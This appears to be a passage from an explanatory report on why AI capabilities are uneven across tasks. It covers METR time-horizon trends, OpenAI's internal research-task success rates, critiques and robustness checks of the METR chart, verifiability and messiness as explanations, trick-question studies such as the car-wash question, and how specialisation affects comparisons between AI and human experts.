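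### Nine benchmarks in 2025

These examples come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 comparison of nine existing benchmarks. METR ran almost no new experiments and instead combined published scores with available information on how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the time horizon that would produce that score.

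| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Time for the horizon to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software, competitive programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
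| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

AI could complete only shorter tasks in computer use than in software and reasoning, but the length of those tasks grew at the same rate. When task length doubles every four months, a fiftyfold gap amounts to a constant delay of just under two years, and METR put computer use about two years behind.

The time horizon for self-driving grew at a different rate. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by about half, so the ratio between them increases more than fivefold every year. In the long run, a difference in rate therefore matters much more than a large difference in level, but it is harder to detect because that takes years of measurements.

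METR called any single benchmark's result fairly noisy, and some of the human completion times were rough. The researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how long each question takes in a mock AIME mathematics competition, based on experience taking the real exam. For another set of mathematics problems, Kwa built a small app and timed himself. The choice of benchmarks may also make AI look more capable than it is, since people tend to build tests in areas where they expect progress soon. The benchmarks included almost nothing from management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

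Only the computer-use tests had short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether weak areas generally catch up or stagnate. Some of the weakness in computer use may have been superficial. In one test, OSWorld, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined. If computer use had a horizon of about two minutes in March 2025 and kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026. This projection relies on an old trend, but it gives an idea of how out of date the 2025 levels are.

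### From one hour to 27

METR first estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimated task length went down for GPT-4 and up for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

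Both calculations used mostly the same models, and a modest change in the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. A difference of that size between two fields is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving faster in one of them. The gap between self-driving and software is far too large to explain this way, but the doubling times on the reasoning and software benchmarks, which range from two to six months, may differ partly because of the questions each benchmark happened to include.

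The estimates also became less certain as models improved. In the January revision, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, with a plausible range from under three hours to over twelve. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the range was five to 66 hours, according to Lee. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

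The November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used longer tasks, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (about 110 days). METR had previously found a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The horizon of up to 27 hours applies to tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best model managed about an hour.

Even people who follow these numbers closely have had trouble predicting them. Early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. A month later, Cotra reconsidered in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The original forecast turned out to be close to METR's November figure, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

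### Work with no answer key

METR can measure a time horizon only on tasks with a clear pass or fail, so its update also included work that is harder to score. Models rated philosophical arguments and designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers judged. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

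Those two reports are compatible if the bar represents competent work rather than work a researcher would go on to use. But the press headline was that models lag on judgement, while Kinniment and colleagues also stress that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Both claims are probably true of evaluation design. For philosophy, "fell short of human performance" doesn't specify whether the models were slightly or far behind, and human ratings have the weaknesses that Cooper and colleagues tried to guard against.

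Neither result is measured in hours. METR estimates that computer use was two years behind software in 2025, but it has no comparable estimate for designing evaluations or judging arguments. There is therefore no common scale for the work where people seem to have the strongest claim to a lead over AI. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI's effects will be gradual, told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models were weak on them.

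METR has also tried a measure based on money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500.

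Six models each had up to $10,000 to spend. METR checked the gains and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle but found many of them unoriginal.

A faster training run can be checked with a stopwatch, so this contest shows that easy checking doesn't guarantee a long time horizon. The models ran short of good ideas, and METR's interviews suggest that human contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The test dates from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November, models usually matched or beat the skilled people in their tests on coding and optimisation tasks.

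### What the companies' own records show

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

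In OpenAI's November figures, which count only work that agents finished alone, success rates varied at least as much with the kind of work as with its length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The 26-point gap between communication and infrastructure is larger than the 11-point drop from two-to-four-hour tasks to four-to-eight-hour ones. Some of that gap may exist because the communication tasks were shorter.

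METR's formula can convert OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. The calculation below treats every task in a group as having the group's midpoint length on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 for the other, and runs the curve through both points.

| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
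| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon barely moved because agents improved a lot on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, which flattened the curve. Two points always fit a curve like this exactly, so the calculation doesn't test the formula. The 80% row is a guess about where the curve goes, since 16 minutes is far shorter than any task in the calculation.

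Naam gets a similar 80% horizon, 16 minutes, from OpenAI's fuller data, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, it published a similar chart for a single period, from which Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predicted. Anthropic has published nothing as detailed. It removed the most important evidence from METR's recent study of Anthropic's research speed, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

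Naam concludes that benchmarks overstate AI's real horizon by 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The benchmark horizons in these ratios are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon. This gives about nine hours for OpenAI. The longest 80% horizon that Naam shows on METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's real horizon of 16 minutes, although the true gap is probably larger, since OpenAI's October agents were newer than Mythos Preview.

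Naam grants that exponential growth makes up gaps like this. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. The 18-month estimate holds only if horizons on company tasks are also growing at that pace. The 50% horizon seems to be growing at about that pace, but the 80% horizon does not.

### Why the horizons are so much shorter at work

Part of the gap comes from the people AI is compared with. METR's testers lack the context that a researcher at OpenAI has, and Naam cites estimates that an expert in the area could be up to ten times faster. Measured against someone ten times faster, METR's 27 hours would shrink to 2.7, which is close to the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's figures. If the tenfold estimate is right, context might explain most of the gap at 50%, but it can't explain all of the 33-fold gap at 80%.

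Requests at work are also less clear than test questions. METR writes its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. A researcher who tells an agent to "find out why this run is slow" may not know whether the question has an answer. People would fail some of those tasks too, but OpenAI's figures don't include researchers' success rate on the same requests. Naam tries to adjust for this, but only a human baseline could show how much of the agents' 54% failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks comes from agents doing worse than people.

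Results also depend on how the work is scored. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A colleague might reject code that passes every test. TechRadar reports the same problem at OpenAI, where assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct.

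The company data also have weaknesses. OpenAI uses an AI agent to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the work succeeded, and its September analysis left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Errors in the estimated lengths would count some hard tasks as short and some easy ones as long. This would flatten the curve of success rate against task length, lowering the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. Researchers also avoid delegating tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises its success rate, and they delegate harder tasks as they come to trust it, which hides some of its improvement.

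These effects should differ between fields. A mathematician with a precisely stated conjecture is in almost the same position as METR's testers, with a fixed question and a definite test of success, but a manager deciding which of three projects to cancel is not. The gap between benchmark and workplace performance is therefore probably smallest where AI already has its greatest lead, so ranking fields by benchmark horizon would understate how much AI's performance at real work varies between them.

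### The case against the chart

In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin argued that METR's measure gives almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. One objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR's own paper supplies much of the evidence. It says that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended, that no task requires working with or against other agents, and that few tasks penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Another objection is that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people drawn from its own peers.

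The point about realism is sound, and the OpenAI data show how much it matters, but "almost nothing" is an overstatement. OpenAI's agents have also been succeeding on longer and longer tasks, all from researchers who needed them done. METR's chart showed the right trend, even where it overstated the level.

Besides raising the issue of reliability, Marcus pointed out that real software engineers oversee projects lasting months or years, and that much of the recent progress may come from tools such as code interpreters rather than the language models themselves. The last point matters little for a comparison with people, because METR's testers had tools too, and someone choosing between hiring a person and using an agent cares about the whole system.

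On reliability, METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, so a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar on its tasks. The OpenAI figures suggest that the two trends may have diverged in ordinary research work during 2026, so Marcus's objection is stronger there than on the chart he was criticising.

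*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) directly tested the complaint about METR's testers by rerunning the analysis at the end of November, treating the human times as uncertain. METR averages only successful attempts, so if three testers finish a task in two hours and three others give up, it still counts as a two-hour task. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had made a similar correction for other benchmarks in 2025 but not for its own tasks, arguing that many testers failed for reasons that don't apply to AI.

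If METR's testers as a group were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every task length by the same amount shifts the whole line on the chart up or down without changing its slope.

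An error in the recorded times that grows with task length would change the chart's slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, and asked METR for the data to check. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and recent models have improved faster than the chart shows.

Comparisons between fields have a similar problem, because each field has different testers. How far ahead AI seems to be in mathematics depends partly on how fast Kwa solves mathematics problems, and its apparent lead in computer use depends partly on the speed of whoever demonstrated the computer tasks. An error of 2.3 times is a little more than one doubling, or about four months of progress. That is much smaller than a gap of 40 to 100 times, but it could change the order of fields whose horizons all lie between 50 and 200 minutes.

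## Why does AI advance faster on some tasks than on others?

In 2025 the gap between AI's time horizons for software and for operating a computer was far too large to be explained by who timed the tasks. The cause must lie in the tasks or in how companies train models. Moravec's evolutionary argument is not enough to explain it, as the contrast between proofs and philosophy showed. Researchers have proposed several other causes, which overlap considerably.

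### Work that a computer can score

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards its successful attempts, so it needs a quick way to tell which ones succeeded. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy writes that a model can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some tasks are even harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check, which the table applies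 to three kinds of work.

| Wei's condition | Formal proof | Medical diagnosis | Choice of research direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | Usually, once later tests or the course of the illness settle it | No, experts can disagree for decades |
| Checking takes seconds | Often, though very long proofs take more | Yes for old cases with a known outcome, no for a new patient | No, it takes years |
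| Many answers can go through checking at once | Yes | Yes for old cases only | No, someone has to pursue each direction |
| The check tracks quality closely | Almost perfectly, if the formal statement is right | Fairly well, though records contain errors and a lucky guess counts as right | Poorly, since good ideas fail through bad luck |
| Answers can be ranked | No, a proof passes or fails | Partly, since a wrong diagnosis can be close | Only by disputed measures such as citations |

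A formal proof fails only the last condition, and Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a graded score anyway.

Diagnoses can be checked in some cases but not in others. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own test from problems that only resemble others with known answers. A model can work on one conjecture thousands of times and learn from the checker each time. It can't do that with a patient whose illness nobody has identified, so it has to train on old cases and apply what it learned. The journal cases in Microsoft's study had known answers, so they tested the side of medicine that suits this kind of training. A model might learn to choose research directions in a similar way, if it were given the state of a field in 2010 and its choices were scored against what happened next, but outcomes are known only for the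 directions that people pursued.

Wei's main evidence for the law is that most benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that it is hard for benchmarks without a good check to become popular. This weakens his argument, because most popular benchmarks would be checkable even if AI were improving just as fast on everything else. The law is also hard to refute, since it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". Comparisons that include both tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't are better evidence. In METR's November tests, for example, models did well on checkable tasks but trailed people at judging arguments.

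AI's difficulty with reading analog clocks is a problem for Wei's account. A programmer could generate a million pictures of clocks with known times, which would meet nearly every condition in the table. Yet early in 2026 the best model on ClockBench was right only half the time. The law describes how easily a company could train a skill, so this weakness may only mean that no company had made the effort.

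### What developers choose to train

In his talk *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy (2026) attributes AI's uneven abilities to a combination of whether a task is verifiable and whether labs care about it. Companies build more training environments for skills that customers pay for, such as coding, and skip many others that would be just as easy to score.

Karpathy's example is chess, which OpenAI's models played much better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. He believes the main reason was that someone at OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess to the training data, though many people took the improvement as a sign of growing general ability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, confirms that GPT-4's training data included chess games written as lists of moves, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. The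 paper doesn't give the number of games or compare the data with GPT-3.5's, so it doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from the games.

A written version of the talk, Karpathy's *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which an AI model drafted and Karpathy read over, puts the idea as a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Because the terms are multiplied, AI should not be exceptionally good at any task that scores near zero on one of them. Clock reading, for example, is easy to verify but has little economic value. The formula would be more useful if outsiders could measure training attention, but companies rarely publish how much effort they put into each skill. Anyone can therefore explain a weakness afterwards by saying that developers must have neglected it.

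The amount of data doesn't explain every weakness either. Models have presumably read a great many published philosophical arguments and replies to them, but they still misjudge simple objections. A model can't learn which of two published opinions is right just by reading a lot of philosophy.

### Messy tasks

AI can also do well on one programming task and badly on another when both have automatic tests and both matter to developers. METR's March 2025 paper investigated one possible reason. Its researchers had noticed that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information, so METR had two contractors and a researcher rate its longer tasks on 16 features of messy real work. These include limited resources that the worker can't replenish (such as a fixed number of guesses), situations that are hard to reset, early mistakes that can't be undone, unfamiliar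 problems, and the need to coordinate with something else in real time.

Messy tasks also take people longer, so METR predicted the models' success rates from the time people needed and compared the predictions with the results. With each additional messy feature, the success rate fell about 8 percentage points further below the prediction. Messiness therefore makes tasks harder for AI by more than it does for people. On METR's curve, for a model that succeeds about half the time, an 8-point drop has about the same effect as making the task one and a half times as long.

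But AI improved at about the same rate on messier and neater tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Messiness would then delay AI by a fixed amount of time. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, one extra messy feature would set it back by about two months.

Two things limit this result. METR's tasks had an average of 3.2 of the 16 features and never more than 8, while METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Nobody knows whether the penalty stays the same that far outside the measured range. METR also chose the features partly because they seemed likely to be hard for the models available at the time. It warns that this could exaggerate the link and make it a poor guide to much later models.

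Some of the 16 features also make practice harder. A model can't attempt a task thousands of times if nobody can reset the task, or if each attempt uses up something scarce. So messiness and poor verifiability may partly be the same thing. Messiness doesn't explain failures on short, tidy questions that have one right answer.

### Missing context

Experts are fast partly because they know a particular workplace. METR gave contractors a set of fixes to its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well on these fixes as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Separately, METR's testers tried four repairs from a public benchmark. The benchmark's annotators had estimated that each would take an engineer who knew the code slightly less than 15 minutes, but the repairs took the testers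 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

An AI agent usually starts a job as a newcomer. New employees learn what they need over weeks or months, but an agent gets only what someone writes down for it. Much of what experienced people know is tacit, meaning they use it without putting it into words, so it is missing from both the training data and the request. This would help explain why AI did so well in pure mathematics. The definitions and earlier results behind a conjecture are mostly published, whereas a law firm's sense of what a particular judge will tolerate is not.

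Supplying the context does not always help, though. In the Michigan study of statistical reviews, a checklist and course notes did not fix the agent's weakness in argument and interpretation. Perhaps a checklist can't capture the relevant knowledge, or perhaps the agent had enough information but used it badly.

A mistake in one of Karpathy's projects looks like the latter. Customers signed in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payment company. The coding agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two would not get what they had paid for. The agent could have avoided this without inside information, because it is common knowledge that many people have several email addresses.

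### Walking to the car wash

Most models made the same kind of mistake on the car-wash question, even though it involves no specialist knowledge or messy environment. They recommended walking the 50 metres, which would leave the car behind.

*BrainBench* (March 2026), a set of trick questions, found that models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint like this one. The paper attributes this to models defaulting to the answer that is usually right for similar-sounding questions. Walking is usually the sensible way to cover 50 metres, and people seldom write about the exceptions.

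Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *The Model Says Walk*. They measured how strongly seven models that anyone can download favoured walking over driving to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Walking makes sense if the coffee shop is near, but the car has to be at the car wash, so distance should not affect that choice. In all seven models, however, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in the same way as for the coffee shop, and the purpose of the trip only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six models recommended walking to the car wash at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose driving at every distance, but mainly because it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres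 away.

A right answer can therefore be misleading, so Li and colleagues wrote 100 everyday questions in pairs. A hidden constraint applies in one version, and a small edit removes it in the other, for example by having the person go to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model's score is how often it acts on the constraint when it applies, minus how often it does so when it doesn't. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always says to drive gets 0.

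| | Acts on the constraint when it applies | Acts on it when it does not | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Nine of the ten models scored below the human raters. The human score is probably too high, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which the raters mostly agreed. Models missed constraints mainly when something had to be physically present, as in the car-wash question. They acted on this type of constraint 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for every other type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model chose driving 46% of the time. Li and colleagues also tested three prompts, such as one asking for step-by-step thinking,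 on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable gain, and it was small.

Relying on the most obvious cue doesn't explain the results in the third column. A model that considered only distance would walk to buy the gift card, but every model in the study sometimes acted on a constraint that wasn't there, and did so more often than people. The models may also have learned to favor the cautious option, which would raise their scores on ordinary trick questions without any better reasoning.

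Many people also get the car-wash question wrong, so AI compares better with humans on it than most would expect. For its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the AI company Opper had a survey firm put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said to drive. That was better than 48 of the 53 models, but the other five were more reliable than the average person. AI's results also depend on the format of the question. Karpathy complained in his talk that Claude Opus 4.7 still recommended walking, while the older Opus 4.6 missed none of the constraints in Li and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues tested models from July 2026 at the latest, so their study doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

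### Small models with known training

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data their leading models were trained on, so it is hard to trace a failure to its cause. Small models trained on known data avoid this problem. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained one on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, solved each one with a conventional program, and wrote the solutions as sentences in a 17-symbol language. The model, which has the same basic design as ChatGPT's, learned to predict the next symbol and so the next move.

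The model failed on only two of 3,000 new boards. It can't have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Yet it failed on a board that needed one move, and on an already solved board it made a few moves and then attempted an impossible one. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

This failure comes from the training boards. Random boards are almost always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million of them would probably include none that easy. The model encountered nearly solved positions only at the end of long solutions, never as starting points. People learn the easy boards first, so a person who could solve the hard ones would never fail on the easy ones.

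The puzzle shows that a model can fail on a problem that looks easy to people, because the problem is rare. The car-wash question may be difficult for the same reason. But Bhatia's model learned one narrow task purely by imitation. Leading models are trained on highly varied text and also with rewards, so they should have far fewer gaps of this sort, and the gaps should be harder to predict.

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied what a network learns about the steps behind an answer when it is trained only on the answer. Each round of the task shows a board that places weights in five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot, and the upper layer is to predict what kind of board comes next. The kind of board depends on whether the total in slot 1 is low, middling or high, and on a hidden setting. A high total in slot 1 switches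 the setting on, a low total switches it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. Tsiokos trained small networks only on the prediction and then examined what they had learned about the totals.

The networks had learned the part they needed, the slot 1 total. A simple program could recover it from their internal states 97 to 98% of the time, but could recover the other totals only 5 to 10% of the time. The networks' average prediction error was more than thirty times smaller than Tsiokos's pass mark. But on sequences built to test them, their worst predictions put about 25 percentage points of probability on the wrong outcome, as large an error as if they had confused the hidden setting being on with it being off. Most misread boards had totals close to the boundaries between low, middling and high.

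Giving the networks exact totals helped, but how much depended on the encoding. Networks got between 0 and 2 boards wrong with one encoding and between 10 and 317 with another. One more step of training on the prediction also damaged a component that had been adding perfectly, unless Tsiokos stopped that training from reaching it.

If large models behave similarly, rewarding correct final answers would teach a model only as much of the subject as those answers depend on. The model could then seem expert on average but fail badly on an unusual case. The networks in this study had only 16 and 32 units in their two parts, and Tsiokos leaves open whether the same thing happens in larger systems.

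### Training effort as a limited budget

A more general theory comes from Wesley Shu and Peng Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. Training changes a model in many small steps, and each step improves some skills more than others. Shu and Peng Wei define the share of a step's effort that goes to skill i as

Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| / Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|

Here Cᵢ is the model's level at skill i, and ∇Cᵢ is the direction of change that would improve that skill fastest. The gradient g sets the direction of the training step. If a step would raise coding by 9 points and planning by 1, coding's share is 0.9. The theory's main claim is that gains will be uneven if a few skills keep receiving most of the effort. Making the model bigger while training it towards the same goal wouldn't necessarily even them out.

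That is plausible, but the proof of the main theorem has a gap. It derives a minimum gain for each skill and then concludes that the gains must differ by a minimum amount, which doesn't follow. Suppose training first puts two units of effort into coding and planning, split 90 to 10, and then one unit split 10 to 90. Coding has received 1.9 units and planning 1.1. If a unit of effort yields twice as much improvement in the second phase, which the theory's assumptions allow, both skills gain the same amount. Uneven effort therefore makes uneven ability likely but doesn't guarantee it.

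Shu and Wei test none of this on a real model. They make five predictions, including that uneven effort early in training should predict uneven abilities later better than the model's size does. Checking this would require measurements during training, which researchers could make on small open models. The theory allows for interference between skills, which could explain Tsiokos's finding that training on one thing can damage another, but Tsiokos says the experiment doesn't identify interference as the cause.

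With a fixed budget, effort spent on mathematics leaves less for writing. But if the two skills share some underlying structure, training one also improves the other. How uneven AI becomes therefore depends on how much its skills have in common, which nobody can work out from the theory alone.

### Do skills from checkable tasks carry over?

Karpathy thinks progress on work that a model can't practise must come from imitating people or from generalisation, "fingers crossed". If little of what a model learns in one field carries over to others, each round of reinforcement learning should widen the gap between mathematics and, say, moral argument, and a weak area should improve only after someone builds a way to train it. If a lot carries over, a model that learns from code to plan, notice its mistakes and change course should also become a better adviser and critic. Work that can't be checked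 would then trail work that can by a fairly steady interval. These two cases are narrower versions of the contingent and deep worlds, respectively, that Burnham described.

The way agents fail offers some evidence that gains on one kind of task carry over to others. METR compared failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with failed attempts by o1, a reasoning model from the following year. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but only 2 of o1's 32. Avoiding such repetition is useful in almost any job. The equal improvement on METR's messy and neat tasks is also consistent with carry-over, but all of those tasks were scored automatically, so they can show only that ability spreads from neat to messy work when the results are checkable.

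METR's tests of evaluation design go further, because people judged the results, and models improved within a year. The improvement could be carry-over, but AI companies want models that can design evaluations, so they may have trained them for it directly.

The best evidence that the ability to find a proof doesn't fully carry over to explaining it comes from mathematics, where the systems that found the proofs explained them badly. Some of the ability did carry over, since Astra answered Moshkovitz's specific questions about the Unique Games proof well.

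Li and colleagues' results also suggest that general improvements in AI don't automatically carry over to every task. DeepSeek R1, from early 2025, scored 0.84 on their paired questions, while GPT-5.4, a much newer and generally stronger model, scored 0.61. But all the models ran on their default reasoning settings, so GPT-5.4 may have reasoned less than R1 before answering.

Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, for example by having a panel of language models judge a piece of writing. If companies train models this way, the models' writing will improve without any carry-over from mathematics, and an outsider could not tell from rising scores whether skill in mathematics had helped.

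It would also make the results depend on the judges. When Li and colleagues gave a GPT-5.4 judge marking instructions that mentioned the hidden constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on the questions where the constraint didn't apply. With neutral instructions it made no mistakes on the same responses. Claude Opus 4 gave a score of 0.9 to the bad objection about Aunt Dahlia, and a model trained against such a judge would learn to write more objections like it.

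The results so far suggest that gains from training on checkable tasks carry over only partly to uncheckable ones. They carry over most when the uncheckable task includes checkable steps, such as running an analysis or finding the right lemma. These results come from different models and from companies that train on many things at once, so none of them isolates the cause. A cleaner experiment would give one copy of a model extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone and leave another copy unchanged. Graders who didn't know which copy produced which work would then score both on essays, advice and choices of research question.

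## How does specialisation change the comparison?

Human experts specialise because a year spent on cardiology is a year not spent on tax law. AI companies have limited training effort too, but they can buy more of it, and a single model can then answer questions about cardiology, tax law and Old Norse grammar. Because the human has given up breadth for depth and the model has a great deal of breadth, the result of a comparison depends heavily on how many specialities the test covers.

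### One expert, a committee or a whole profession

People give up a lot of breadth when they specialise, which is why scientists with doctorates did worse than guessing on GPQA questions outside their own subject. Suppose a medical exam has ten questions from each of ten specialities. A cardiologist gets nine out of ten on the heart questions and four out of ten in every other speciality, while an AI system gets eight out of ten in all of them.

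| | Heart questions (out of 10) | Whole exam (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiologist | 9 | 45 |
| AI system | 8 | 80 |
| Ten specialists, each answering in their own speciality | 9 | 90 |

This AI system scored almost twice as much as a doctor overall, but less than the doctor in the doctor's own field. A patient who would otherwise see one general practitioner may care most about the system's score of 80, while a hospital that already employs all ten specialists has less reason to.

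A whole profession is harder to score. For almost every question on the exam, some doctor probably knows the answer, so the profession would score close to 100 if each question reached the right person. In practice, referrals are slow and patients see whoever is available, so a profession's performance depends on how well its members work together as well as on what they know.

*The Economics of Intelligence*, by Google DeepMind economist Alex Imas with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, argues that a single AI agent is the wrong unit for predicting economic change, because the competition is between organisations. It distinguishes competence (skill at individual tasks such as coding) from coordination (the ability of agents to work together), which most benchmarks don't yet measure. A thousand copies of one model supply a lot of labour, but they probably make many of the same mistakes, and they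 all know the same things, whereas a thousand doctors know different things.

Human experts used to be most likely to beat AI on narrow tests, but GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on problems that physicists drew from their own papers, so such tests no longer guarantee a human win. Specialisation seems to give experts more of an advantage when it includes unwritten knowledge, such as what the maintainers in METR's study knew about their own software.

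Breadth can also produce discoveries. Suppose one mathematician in ten met each of the four conditions that Thomas Bloom thought necessary for disproving the unit distance conjecture. If the conditions were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. In a profession of 10,000 people, a thousand would meet each condition, but the discovery would still depend on a single person, or on a chance conversation between people who together met all four.

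People who use AI also gain some of this breadth, but they may lose depth. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, who said AI helped them succeed at technical tasks beyond their usual expertise. Many also worried about losing deeper skills, such as writing and critiquing code. At the time, they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, far less than now. If the worry is justified, comparisons between AI and experts will slowly change as the experts lose some of these skills.

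### Who should do which job

Someone who is worse than AI at everything can still be useful. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 proofs or review 10, while a mathematician can write one proof or review one. The AI is a hundred times faster at proving but only ten times faster at reviewing. For each review, the AI gives up ten proofs it could have written, while the mathematician gives up only one. The mathematician therefore has a comparative advantage in reviewing, which means giving up less other work than the AI to do it.

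If the mathematician and the AI have an hour and need one review, the mathematician should do it while the AI writes 100 proofs. If the AI does the review and the mathematician writes a proof, they end up with 91 proofs. In 1817, David Ricardo made the same argument about trade between countries.

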